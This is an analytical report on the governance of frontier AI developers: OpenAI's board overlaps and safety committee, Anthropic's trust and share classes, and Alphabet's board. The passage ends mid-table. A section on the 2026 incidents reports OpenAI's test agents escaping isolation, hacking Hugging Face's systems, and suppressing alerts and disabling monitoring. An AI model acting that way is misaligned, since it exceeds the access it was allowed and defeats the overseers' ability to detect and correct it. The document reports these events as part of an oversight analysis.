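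Christiano also works as a senior technical adviser at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government body that evaluates advanced AI models. The OpenAI Foundation says in a note to its announcement that in that job he will recuse himself from everything to do with OpenAI and from all model evaluations. This should stop him from judging OpenAI's models for the government or seeing its competitors' test results. The recusal does not apply when the SSC has to decide how to respond to a finding by the agency that employs him. The Foundation did not say whether he still owns shares from his time at OpenAI.

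Without the three newcomers, the Foundation's board would have eight members, seven of whom also sit on the company's board. The share of Foundation directors on both boards therefore fell from 88 to 82 percent during the year, although their number rose from seven to nine. The change matters more on the SSC. Before September, one of its members had no seat on the company's board, and now two have none. Any other SSC members must sit on both boards, because all the other Foundation directors do.

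### Directors who do business with OpenAI

Several directors have financial interests in companies that trade with OpenAI. Many of the details became public through *Musk v. Altman*. *OpenAI Report Card* lists these:

- Altman, Greg Brockman (OpenAI's president, who is not a director) and the director Adam D'Angelo own shares in Cerebras, a chip maker. OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with it about two months after the agreement with California.
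- Altman has a stake of about $1.7 billion in Helion, a fusion energy company that has been in talks to sell OpenAI power.
- Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, is chief executive of Sierra, an AI company that is one of OpenAI's business partners.
- Altman's stakes in companies that deal with OpenAI, about nine of them, come to more than $2 billion.

Vélez and Vince also have ties to OpenAI through their banks, which it profiles on its website as customers. Not For Private Gain considers this a possible conflict of interest.

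These interests raise different concerns. The Cerebras contract could make two directors richer even if it is a bad deal for OpenAI. Buying OpenAI's software gives a bank's chief executive no obvious reason to favour a dangerous release, though he might not want to lose a product his staff rely on. The concern about Taylor is that he leads the oversight of OpenAI's management and also runs a business that benefits from good relations with it.

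The memorandum requires most of the company's directors to be independent, meaning that they are not employees and have no relationship or interest "that could compromise their judgment". This definition is broader than a stock exchange's, which lists particular ties. But the company's board decides who meets it, and there is no published list of disqualifying ties. Which directors count as independent depends heavily on how the definition is read.

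| Condition | Foundation's directors | Company's directors |
|---|---|---|
| All directors | 11 | 9 |
| Not an OpenAI employee | 10 | 8 |
| Also has none of the business ties described above | At most 6 | At most 4 |
| Also has no seat on the company's board | 2 | None |

Eight of the nine company directors are independent if only employment counts. If the business ties of Taylor, D'Angelo, Vélez and Vince also count, at most four are, and the company would fall short of the required majority. Counting all such ties may be too strict, since large companies would struggle to find experienced directors without dealings with a supplier of widely used software. But if the two bankers, Vélez and Vince, are considered independent and Taylor and D'Angelo are not, the total is six of nine, so the outcome depends on judgements that OpenAI has not explained.

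Recusal can deal with some of these conflicts. A director with shares in a chip maker can stay out of the discussion and the vote when OpenAI buys from that company. OpenAI announced a stronger conflict-of-interest policy in March 2024, and the memorandum requires one. But Not For Private Gain found in September 2026 that OpenAI had not disclosed the policy's details, so outsiders cannot check when a director must step aside or who enforces the rule. Recusal is least useful for Altman, because a chief executive with interests in about nine trading partners cannot stay out of every decision that affects them.

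According to *OpenAI Report Card*, a committee of the US House of Representatives has opened an investigation into these interests, and ten state attorneys general have asked the federal securities regulator to examine Altman's dealings before any share listing.

### Two formal requests for delay

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on when a model is safe to release, the Safety Advisory Group assesses the risks and recommends safeguards. Stokel-Walker explains that the chief executive, or someone he designates, then decides. The SSC can stop a release, but it does not run the process.

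OpenAI last revised the framework in April 2025, before the restructuring. According to Not For Private Gain, the framework therefore does not describe the split between Foundation and company or the committee's power to halt a release, which the memorandum guarantees.

The best evidence that the committee has acted is Kolter's testimony in *Musk v. Altman* in May 2026. He said the committee had formally requested a delay twice, and had held up releases on many other occasions by asking for more data before a final review. He recalled no pushback from the company. Kolter was under oath in a hostile lawsuit and gave a number, so his testimony is much stronger evidence than a statement that the committee provides robust oversight.

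Not For Private Gain found no details of when or why the committee used its powers, so the publicly known testimony does not show whether the two requests came before or after the agreement with the states. The memorandum lets the committee require a delay, but Kolter spoke of a request, so the committee may never have had to use that power. The lack of pushback may mean that managers respect the committee, or that it asked only for short delays that caused little disruption.

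### The committee and the 2026 incidents

Between May and October 2026, OpenAI repeatedly lost control of AI agents, which are systems that carry out long tasks on their own. In the most serious case, in July, agents running on experimental models got out of an isolated test environment and spent about two and a half days breaking into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI did not realise that its own models were responsible until after Hugging Face disclosed the attack.

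Before that, OpenAI's staff had several chances to intervene. Not For Private Gain reconstructed the sequence from OpenAI's reports and press coverage. In May, a team noticed that supposedly separate agents were communicating with each other. On 27 June, staff traced suspicious activity to a particular test but advised that there was no need to stop it. The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and OpenAI resumed the tests three days later.

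It is unknown whether anyone told the SSC about these events before the attack. OpenAI has said that the committee would oversee its investigation of the failure. In August the investigation led to a technical report from OpenAI and separate published findings from two outside research groups. However, Not For Private Gain found no public account of what the committee had learned, decided or recommended.

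The committee's clearest power, the right to halt releases, would not have helped, because the danger came from tests of models that OpenAI had not released. The broader approval right might cover such tests, since the 2024 resolution refers to model development as well as deployment, but that depends on a contract that outsiders have not seen.

Kolter's right to information may not have helped much either. It guarantees him what the company's directors receive, but in the summer of 2026 that probably did not include the important facts, because the company itself did not understand what was happening. The people who saw the warning signs worked several levels below the board, and the memorandum does not require them to report to the SSC. The 2023 directors had the same problem with the launch of ChatGPT.

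A committee with its own staff might have found out sooner. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation employs anyone to help it oversee the company, although the Foundation has hired people to give away money. The Foundation also had no chief executive. Taylor testified in the *Musk v. Altman* trial that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety", and called the nonprofit "a grantmaking organization". The agreement lets the Foundation's board demand the staff it needs from the company, so the directors share responsibility if the committee has none. Nine of the eleven directors also sit on the company's board.

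OpenAI changed course after the attack. It announced new safeguards on 18 August, promised to update the Preparedness Framework and slowed some of its training. Ten days later it restarted its largest training run. It had also classed a forthcoming model, Astra, as having critical hacking capabilities. The framework calls for safeguards at that level, but OpenAI had not yet written them. It is unclear whether the SSC influenced any of these decisions.

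Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, writes that OpenAI reported in October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. That month Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had dismissed, addressed a letter of complaint to the SSC and two other bodies. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they told these bodies, "you hold oversight responsibility for safety at OpenAI".

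OpenAI's best defence is that models from Anthropic and Meta also gained access to outside systems during tests, as Not For Private Gain acknowledges. The July attack therefore does not show that OpenAI's board was worse than others. But OpenAI is the only one of the three whose board has these written duties, and the company has published very little about how the directors carried them out.

### The attorneys general return

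California opened an investigation of OpenAI in September 2026 and then served a subpoena (Duball, *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*). Fifteen states demanded answers from the company (Pennsylvania Attorney General, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). Delaware served its own subpoena about a year after approving the restructuring (Baker, 2026, *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*).

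On 16 November Bonta sued both the Foundation and the company. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses them of endangering the public and misleading it about their safeguards. It alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped, and that it broke its internal policies. It also reports that OpenAI admitted to Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

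Bonta also accuses OpenAI of obstructing the investigation. According to the complaint, OpenAI answered subpoenas with "a smattering of publicly available information", along with blog posts and redacted messages (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*). If that is true, the 2025 agreement's regular meetings and promise of timely information did not get Bonta what he needed when something went wrong. No court has ruled on these allegations.

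OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told Boone that the suit appeared to single out OpenAI for a problem every major AI developer had identified. He pointed to the technical and independent reports, stronger safeguards and a new framework for identifying misbehaving agents, and said OpenAI had engaged constructively with Bonta's office.

The complaint's first page cites California's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not the charity law under which Bonta's office negotiated the memorandum. Those laws suit a case about harm to outsiders better than one about whether the Foundation's directors did their job. The complaint's introduction also refers to the Foundation and the company together as "OpenAI", without separating what the overseers did from what the managers did. The lawsuit could still reveal who did what if Bonta's lawyers obtain the committee's papers or question its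 members under oath.

### What the agreement gained

Jennings said in 2025 that the reforms required "primacy for safety and security". Ellen Aprill, a nonprofit law specialist, told Stokel-Walker that the settlement offers stronger protection than the earlier proposals, which would have left the nonprofit mainly giving out grants. Even Not For Private Gain, which thinks the restructuring contradicts OpenAI's mission, called the outcome a substantial improvement on the first plan. These judgements seem right, because under that plan Kolter's committee would have had no guaranteed place in the structure, and the attorneys general would have had little say over the company through charity law.

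OpenAI's *Built to benefit everyone* goes further and calls the result the strongest "mission-focused governance in the industry". OpenAI offers no test for that claim, and the agreement's first year provides little evidence for it beyond Kolter's testimony.

Eyes on OpenAI, another coalition of critics, wants Bonta to revisit the agreement. Among other things, it asked him to examine whether the Foundation's structure protects against conflicts of interest, according to the Economic Security Project. The request is reasonable given the overlap and the business ties. Bonta could act on part of it without a new agreement by asking the company's board to explain how it decides which of its directors are independent.

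Other criticisms are weaker. *OpenAI Report Card* says that OpenAI dissolved its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, shortly before the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). Critics also object that OpenAI dropped the word "safely" from its mission statement when it restructured (Gioino, 2026, *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*). The memorandum protects the mission as written in the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation, and Not For Private Gain found no change to the mission since the restructuring. Dropping the word may still reflect OpenAI's priorities, but it does not appear to break the agreement.

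A share listing would test the agreement again. OpenAI filed preliminary paperwork for one in June 2026, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI files paperwork opening the door to becoming a publicly traded company* (2026). Because the Foundation appoints all the directors, a stock exchange would probably treat OpenAI as a controlled company and exempt it from needing a majority of independent directors. The memorandum would still require that majority, but OpenAI's own board would decide which directors count as independent. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that the Foundation's Class N rights and the SSC's contract would both survive the listing. The contract is the greater worry because the terms of the committee's approval right are still private, whereas investors will be able to read about the share rights in the company's charter.

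## Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust and what its share prospectus revealed

Unlike OpenAI, which began as a charity and later took on investors, Anthropic began as a for-profit company and chose to add a body responsible for its mission. Former OpenAI employees founded the company in January 2021, outlined this body in its first investment documents that year, and announced the finished version, the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), in 2023. No attorney general negotiated the trust's terms, so outsiders had to rely mostly on Anthropic's own description until the company filed a prospectus for its share listing on 26 October 2026.

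### A shareholder with no money at stake

Anthropic justified the trust on the grounds that AI could harm people who never deal with the company. Customers, workers and suppliers can bargain over prices and terms, but the general public cannot, although it would suffer much of the harm if an AI model endangered national security or disrupted the economy. Directors answer only to shareholders, even in a public benefit corporation, so Anthropic created what it called "a different kind of stockholder", with votes but no interest in the share price.

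The trust's votes come from Class T shares, which let it elect and remove a growing number of directors. According to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, by Morley, Berger and Simmerman, the trust would elect one of five directors at first, then two, then three, as time passed or the company raised more money. Anthropic promised that the trust would elect a majority within four years in any event. Morley is a law professor at Yale, and the other two are partners at the law firm Wilson Sonsini. All three helped design the trust as Anthropic's outside lawyers, so they know the details but have reason to present them favourably.

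The trust's five trustees hold no equity in Anthropic and are paid only for their time. Anthropic's board chose the first five after a year-long search. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors, but they must first consult the company's directors and chief executive. Managers therefore have a say, but no vote, in selecting the trustees, who choose most of the board.

According to Morley and colleagues, a separate agreement lets the trustees request any information reasonably appropriate to the trust's purpose, though the company may refuse in order to protect customers' secrets or avoid a clearly unreasonable expense. The company must also give the trust advance notice of certain major actions. OpenAI's directors in 2023 had no rights this specific. But the trustees have other careers, and their right to request documents is of limited use if they don't know which documents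 exist.

Anthropic wanted the trustees to concentrate on extreme events. For example, they could make sure the company's leaders had an incentive to test future models for catastrophic risks instead of racing to be first to market. Anthropic did not expect the trust to intervene in daily decisions or ordinary commercial strategy.

Anthropic called the arrangement an experiment. Most changes to it would need the consent of the trustees and either the board or the shareholders, but a "failsafe" would let a sufficiently large supermajority of shareholders change the trust or its powers without the trustees' consent. The required supermajority would rise as the trust gained power, though Anthropic's announcement gave no percentages.

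### Thirty-eight days of majority

Anthropic's board later grew from five seats to seven, so the trust needed to elect four directors for a majority instead of three.

| Date | Change on the board | Directors elected by the trust |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Jay Kreps, a software executive, joins | 1 |
| May 2025 | Reed Hastings, co-founder of Netflix, joins | 2 |
| February 2026 | Chris Liddell, a former White House official, joins | 3 |
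| 14 April 2026 | Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, joins | 4 of 7 |
| 22 May 2026 | Kreps resigns | 3 of 6 |

Anthropic did not say that the trust had picked Liddell, and loops worked it out by elimination. Narasimhan's arrival gave the trust its majority well before the four-year deadline, but it lost that majority 38 days later when Kreps left, presumably because of a conflict of interest. The trust had still not replaced him on 7 October, when loops described the board.

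That left three directors elected by the trust and three elected by shareholders. Under the charter Anthropic adopted in September 2026, the chief executive breaks ties as long as he is a director and has no conflict of interest in the vote. If the two groups had voted against each other, the side of Dario Amodei, the chief executive, would have won. The trust kept the right to elect a majority throughout, and could have regained its majority by filling the vacant seat.

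The trustees changed even faster than the directors. Of the original five, only the chair, Neil Buddy Shah of the Clinton Health Access Initiative, remained by October 2026. Jason Matheny, head of the research organisation RAND, left in December 2023. Paul Christiano, the alignment researcher who now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, left in April 2024. Anthropic (2026) announced in January that Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court judge, had joined. He was still a trustee when Ben Bernanke, the former head of the US Federal Reserve, joined in June.

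By late October Cuéllar had also left. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) lists four trustees and an empty seat. The trustees were Shah, Bernanke, Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank, and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* that Stubbs had joined that month.

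This turnover has probably made the trust less dependent on the founders' first choices, because serving trustees have picked everyone except Shah. It has also left the trust short of experience with the company and of AI safety expertise. Anthropic said in 2023 that the trustees would have backgrounds in AI safety, among other fields, but none of the four trustees in October had made a career in it, as Christiano had. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the trust "continues to look like a good governance body, not an AI safety body", which seems accurate. Trustees can hire or consult specialists, but they still have to decide which ones to believe.

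Bernanke's appointment also shows that trustees do more than oversee the company. Anthropic said he would contribute to its economic research and other work. A trustee who helps with research will learn more about the company than one who only reads quarterly reports, but he may also come to think of its managers as colleagues.

### What the charter showed

Early critics complained that outsiders could not tell how much power the trust had. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a post on the blog AI Lab Watch, pointed out that shareholders could apparently overrule, change or abolish the trust, on terms that Anthropic had not published. The trust's power depends heavily on the majority required. If an override needs 85 percent of the votes, holders of slightly more than 15 percent can block it, but if it needs 60 percent, a handful of large investors might be able to remove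 the trustees whenever they liked.

The same blog later published the company's charter in *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*. One clause allowed for two alternative supermajorities:

- at least 85 percent of all general votes, leaving out the trust's own shares;
- at least half of the Series A preferred stock (shares from an early investment round) and 75 percent of the other voting preferred stock, together with a condition concerning the founders.

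Longterm Wiki's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2026) lists the threshold as 75 percent until November 2025, while the charter sets it at 85 percent. If both are right, the threshold rose, as Anthropic had promised.

But the clause did not seem to be the failsafe. The blog, in a post also published on the forum LessWrong as *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, read it to mean that the Class T shares would be permanent unless the trust agreed to convert them. The post called that reading "crazy", but loops read the September 2026 charter the same way and found that conversion needed the trust's consent as well as the supermajorities. The charter therefore gave shareholders no way to bypass the trustees, although Anthropic had said that one existed.

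Outsiders could learn from the charter who elected each board seat, but not who could take away the trust's power to elect directors, or whether the trust was free to use that power as it liked. The rules for removing the power were presumably in the trust agreement, which was private. The charter also mentioned a voting agreement to which the trust appears to be a party, and loops noted that this could oblige the trust to elect particular directors. In October loops asked Anthropic to publish both agreements and thought the listing might make them public.

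The charter gave more detail about the trust's right to notice. Anthropic must notify the trustees before it transfers a sufficiently capable model to someone else or before a majority of its shares change hands. The trustees cannot veto either step, but the notice gives them time to speak to the directors they elected.

### Five kinds of share

Anthropic's founders had no special votes until the company prepared to go public. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported in August 2026 that the company was about to give them supervoting power to help protect them from shareholder pressure. Anthropic then asked shareholders to approve the plan, according to The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*.

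Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the filing that contains the prospectus, sets out the result.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Share of profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | One per share, together 49.9 percent of general votes | Yes |
| F (one share) | A company owned by seven co-founders | 50.1 percent of general votes | No |
| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of directors | No |
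| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters only | No |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires one | Yes |

Only the Class T share counts in the election of the trust's directors, so the percentages for Class A and Class F do not apply there. The Class T share has no vote on general matters such as shareholder resolutions. On all matters except that election, the founders alone have a majority, and Anthropic cannot dilute it by issuing new shares.

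The seven founders can keep a majority of the general votes while owning very little of Anthropic. Lichtenberg reports that each owns about 240 million Class A shares, and that a block of 846.8 million shares in the company's charitable fund amounts to about 5 percent of the company. This implies about 17 billion shares in all, so the founders together own roughly a tenth. Each has pledged to give away 80 percent of their stake. They would then own about 2 percent of Anthropic and still cast 50.1 percent of the general votes.

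Four of the seven founders have to agree on how to vote the Class F share. If no majority agrees, its votes are split in the same proportions as the Class A shareholders' votes. Public investors could decide a contested vote only in that case. The share disappears once the founders' company has had fewer than three founders as members for 90 days. The number of founders needed for a majority shrinks as founders leave, so with three left, two could control most general votes at a company worth more than a trillion dollars.

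Dina (2026), in *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic*, adds that the founders may name ranked successors in confidence. Outsiders therefore cannot find out who is next in line. It was also unclear who counted as a founder. Ben Mann has worked at Anthropic since its founding, and on 14 October the company publicly called him a co-founder. Twelve days later, it said in a footnote to the prospectus that he would have no say over the Class F share.

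Amazon and Google supply Anthropic with computing power and also compete with it, so it is a real strength that neither can use Class N shares to elect a director. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the exhibits to the filing cap Amazon's stake at 12 percent, but also let Google tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets. A partner with that kind of contract can make a delayed release expensive even without a board seat.

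Anthropic amended the filing in early November, adding third-quarter results and text about AI safety, according to Rijo (2026) in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. The new version put the company's commitments to buy computing power at $895.4 billion, compared with revenue of $17 billion in the quarter. Even independent directors will have these commitments in mind when they postpone a profitable model.

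Anthropic completed the offering on 20 November, selling 1.127 billion shares at $83 each for a total of about $93.5 billion (Anthropic, 2026). The buyers cannot elect any directors unless the founders fail to agree.

### Independence at a controlled company

Anthropic is a controlled company under Nasdaq's rules. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report, traces this status to the trust's power over the board. Anthropic created the trust to make its directors more independent, but the status now allows Anthropic not to follow some of Nasdaq's independence rules.

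Anthropic has already used one exemption from Nasdaq's rules. Nasdaq normally expects independent directors to handle nominations, but Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and the chief executive's sister, sits on the nominating committee. The trust elects most directors, which limits the damage, but she still helps choose the other candidates. She also chairs the board, so she leads the meetings at which directors are supposed to question her brother.

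In October the board had six members, two of whom were the Amodeis. Yasmin Razavi, a partner at the venture capital firm Spark Capital, held the seat that earlier investors had filled. The trust had elected the other three, Hastings, Liddell and Narasimhan. Four of the six would count as independent if Razavi does, despite being a partner at a large investor, and three if she does not. Anthropic promises that its trustees hold no equity, but the promise does not cover the directors they elect.

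Hastings is the lead independent director. Narasimhan and Liddell are the two members of a safety and risk committee. The trust appointed both of them to the board, so the committee's membership is more independent of management than the full board's, but neither is an AI researcher. It is also unclear whether they could halt a dangerous release, as OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can. The prospectus appears to have a gap on this point, which the law scholar Kevin Frazier described to Stokel-Walker.

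### Who can overrule the trust

Mowshowitz concluded from the prospectus that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees join them. The new Class E shares are important for this reason. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026), a newsletter's guide to the filing, also describes the Class E votes as covering specified protections.

Mowshowitz's list of takeaways does not include what majority of employees would be needed, and the old charter's figures are a poor guide because they depended partly on votes by holders of preferred stock, which normally turns into common stock when a company lists. The 85 percent threshold may no longer exist in any form.

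The change in who holds the power is clearer than the change in numbers. Morley and colleagues had described the failsafe as protection for shareholders against the trustees. After the listing, outside shareholders cannot win a general vote that the founders oppose. The failsafe, which Anthropic first justified as protection for investors, now depends on the founders, who include the chief executive and president, and on people who work for them.

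Involving employees has some merit. They know the models best, and many joined Anthropic because they worry about AI. They might refuse to take power away from trustees who were trying to stop a dangerous release. But they also work for the founders, and many own shares whose value could fall if a release were delayed. OpenAI's staff sided with their chief executive in 2023 without hearing the board's evidence.

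### A dispute over one release

Suppose Anthropic's founders want to release a model in three weeks, but the trustees want a three-month delay because they have seen test results suggesting that the model would help criminals break into hospital networks.

1. **The trustees object.** They can demand more test results and give advice, but they cannot order a delay. Popular AI notes that the prospectus expressly denies the trust any authority over daily management or strategy. If nothing else happens, the founders prevail.
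2. **The board votes.** If every seat is full and all four trust-elected directors favour the delay, it passes by four votes to three. If one of the four sides with management, it fails by the same margin. With one of the trust's seats empty, the result could be three against three, and under the September charter the chief executive would decide.
3. **The trustees replace a director.** They can use the Class T share to remove the director who voted against them and elect someone else. The founders' 50.1 percent does not count in this election. The delay then passes, and the new majority could dismiss Dario Amodei if he ignored it.
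4. **The founders use their own share.** They can replace the three other directors and decide general resolutions. Neither step removes the trust's four directors, so the delay stands.
5. **The founders turn to the employees.** If enough employees vote with them, they overrule the trust and the founders prevail. If not, the trust does.

The trust therefore wins against the founders alone but loses if employees side with them. Even to beat the founders alone, the trustees in this example would have to find a director, elect that person and call a meeting within three weeks. By October, they had left Kreps's seat empty for more than four months. They would do better to keep every seat full and have a candidate in reserve.

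Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a Wall Street Journal article in German, describes the trust as opaque and says it can stop company decisions. The trust can do so only indirectly, as shown above. The directors are also free to disagree with the trustees, so a director could conscientiously reject the delay and lose their seat for it.

These steps leave out what people might do outside the rules. The founders could threaten to resign and the staff to follow them, as at OpenAI in 2023. Anthropic's trustees would be in a weaker legal position under that pressure than OpenAI's directors were, because their opponents could also defeat them lawfully.

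The arrangement works much better in the opposite case, where the founders want to delay a model and investors object. The investors could do almost nothing, because they could not remove the founders' three directors or the trust's four. The Irish Times' *After Anthropic’s public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026) predicts that Anthropic will spend its first years on the stock market asking for patience while it burns billions of dollars. Its founders and trustees can keep to their plans even if investors lose patience.

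### The prospectus and the 2023 announcement

| Subject | Anthropic's account in 2023 | Position in the 2026 filing | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust's directors | A majority within four years | A majority of authorised seats | Confirmed |
| Trustees | Financially disinterested, with varied expertise | The same | Confirmed |
| Daily management | The trust is not expected to intervene | The trust has no authority over it | Confirmed and made firmer |
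| Founders' votes | No special class | 50.1 percent of general votes | Added |
| Employees' votes | No special class | Class E, on limited matters | Added |
| Investors' own director | A new seat, so that investors always have a voice | The founders' share decides every seat the trust doesn't fill | Changed |
| Overriding the trust | A large supermajority of shareholders | The founders and employees together, on Mowshowitz's reading | Changed |

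The filing confirmed most of what Anthropic had said about the trust, but it showed a larger change in who elects the other directors. In 2023, the trust, the common shareholders and the later investors could all elect directors. Now the trust and the seven founders elect the whole board. The earlier announcement described the trust's powers fairly well but gave no indication that the founders would control nearly everything else.

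The prospectus is specific about share rights but vaguer elsewhere. Anthropic writes that the trust "is intended to operate as an independent body", which states an intention and would be hard to prove false. Mowshowitz thinks the company wanted to claim a grand mission while sounding as much like a normal business as possible, and that it played down both the dangers of AI and its willingness to pay for safety. If so, investors and the public learned more from the document about who sits on the board than about how it would act.

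### Is the override a flaw?

Fried and Reiter call the failsafe a "kill switch". They argue that it makes Anthropic safer for investors, because trustees who act recklessly can lose their power, but less safe for the public, because trustees who fear losing it may do too little. They suggest that it may be why Anthropic has so far avoided a crisis like those at OpenAI and Ben & Jerry's.

Their evidence for that suggestion is thin. When they published their paper in early May 2026, directors elected by the trust had held a majority of the board for less than three weeks. Before April, the trust's directors could not have outvoted the others. The lack of a crisis is therefore weak evidence that the switch works.

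The prospectus also complicates the argument of Fried and Reiter, who assumed that investors held the switch. If the founders and employees hold it, outside investors have lost much of their protection, and the trustees have to worry less about the share price and more about the chief executive. The founders' interests will often match the investors', since each founder owned about $20 billion of shares at the offering price. But the two groups may disagree about safety, and that is when investors would most want protection from the trustees and the public would most want the trustees to be strong.

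Frazier called the choice of five trustees "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". The gamble on the founders is larger, because their voting power has no fixed end date, whereas trustees have no financial stake and face re-election by their colleagues every year. Anthropic says in the filing, as quoted by Reuters, that the founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". They may well be, but in 2023 Anthropic argued that good intentions at the top were not enough, because directors' incentives all pushed them towards shareholders' interests. The founders are shareholders too, so Anthropic's argument for checks also applies to them.

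Mowshowitz expects the founders to run Anthropic more or less indefinitely, and the trust to take over once enough of them have left. The rules fit that forecast, because the Class T share has no expiry date and the trust would still elect most directors after the founders' share had gone. The board would then divide into three groups with staggered three-year terms, so outside shareholders could replace the directors they elect only slowly. The trustees, who by then would probably all have been chosen by earlier trustees, would be the most powerful group at the company.

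## Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI: AI developers without a separate mission body

Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have no separate mission body like the OpenAI Foundation or Anthropic's trust. Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, Google's parent company, and xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, belongs to Elon Musk's rocket company, SpaceX. At Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX, founders hold enough votes to replace the board.

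Independent directors still have some influence at such companies. They can question executives, vote against a plan, review deals between the company and its founder, and resign in public. But if they block something the founder badly wants, they can expect the founder to vote them out at the next election. Directors of a large parent company also have less time for AI safety. Alphabet's board, for example, oversees a search engine, a video site, a cloud business and self-driving cars as well as Google DeepMind.

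### Alphabet's board

Alphabet does well on formal independence. Its *Notice of 2026 Annual Meeting of Shareholders and Proxy Statement* (2026) lists ten directors, seven of whom the board considers independent under Nasdaq's criteria. The other three are the founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, and the chief executive, Sundar Pichai. John Hennessy, a computer scientist and former president of Stanford University, chairs the board. Only independent directors sit on the committees for audit, risk, pay and nominations.

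Page has 27.4 percent of Alphabet's votes and Brin has 25.3 percent, for a total of 52.7 percent. They own only about 11 percent of the voting shares, but nearly all of their shares carry ten votes each. Alphabet lists shareholders' right to remove directors without cause among its good governance practices. In effect, Page and Brin control this right when they vote together.

Three of the seven independent directors have served for more than twenty years: Ram Shriram since 1998, John Doerr since 1999 and Hennessy since 2004. Doerr chairs the venture capital firm Kleiner Perkins and holds 1.6 percent of Alphabet's votes. Between January 2025 and March 2026, Alphabet's investment arms put about $42 million into companies that Kleiner Perkins funds had also backed. Those funds invested about $120 million in Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving car company. Alphabet considers none of these investments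 material to Doerr, and the sums are tiny for a company of its size. Only four of the seven would count as independent under a stricter standard that excludes directors with a long history with the founders.

In October 2025 Alphabet's board created a Risk and Compliance Committee, which met once before the end of the year. Its three members are the same three who make up the audit committee, so it brought no additional directors into oversight. It has good powers to investigate, with full access to Alphabet's records and employees and the right to hire outside advisers without management's consent. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has no such express right to hire experts, but it can halt a release, a power Alphabet does not list for its committee.

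A Canadian church pension fund and other investors asked Alphabet in 2026 to add oversight of AI to the audit committee's charter. They complained that Alphabet had removed civil and human rights from its committees' duties in October 2025. The board opposed the request, arguing that all ten directors already oversee AI and know a great deal about technology, and that broadly worded charters keep committees "nimble and flexible".

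The last argument has some force, since Hennessy won computing's highest prize and another independent director, the chemist Frances Arnold, uses AI to design enzymes. The first is weaker. AI is too important to Alphabet for most directors to ignore, but when the whole board shares a duty, it is hard to tell who was responsible after a failure. In the Boeing case, the judge counted it against the directors that no committee was directly responsible for safety. The proposal failed in June 2026, along with every other shareholder proposal at the meeting. None could have passed if both founders voted against it.

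### DeepMind's attempt to become independent

After Google bought DeepMind in 2014, the London laboratory's leaders sought something closer to a mission body, negotiating for years over an independent legal structure for their sensitive research. Their ideas included a partial spin-off and a legal form that nonprofit groups use (Singh, 2021, *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?*). DeepMind told its staff in late April 2021 that Google had ended the talks, according to the Wall Street Journal report quoted in Slashdot's *Google Unit DeepMind Tried and Failed to Win AI Autonomy From Parent*. An ethics board made up mostly of Google executives was to review DeepMind's work instead.

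That board would fail the test of appointment, because its members answered to the company whose plans they were reviewing. DeepMind also hurt its chances by asking for independence after the sale, when its owner could refuse. Anthropic outlined its trust in its first investment documents, so investors who disliked the idea could decline to invest.

*Playing catch up in A.I., Google merges its DeepMind and Brain research* (Alba and Love, 2023) reports that Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI research group, in April 2023 to speed up its work. A spin-off would now have to divide the staff and models that the merger combined. In August 2026 Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder, gave up day-to-day control and became the unit's chairman. Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026) reports that his successor, Koray Kavukcuoglu, answers to Pichai.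 Hassabis may keep considerable personal influence, but the announcement did not give him a veto.

### Who can stop a Gemini release

Google's *Progress Report* (2026) describes a forum that approves new models and a council that advises on artificial general intelligence (AGI). Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is the company's policy on severe risks. If a model has reached one of the policy's danger thresholds, an "appropriate governance function" must normally find the remaining risk acceptable before Google releases the model.

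| Body | Members | Power over a release |
|---|---|---|
| Launch Review forum | Not named | Approves releases of models |
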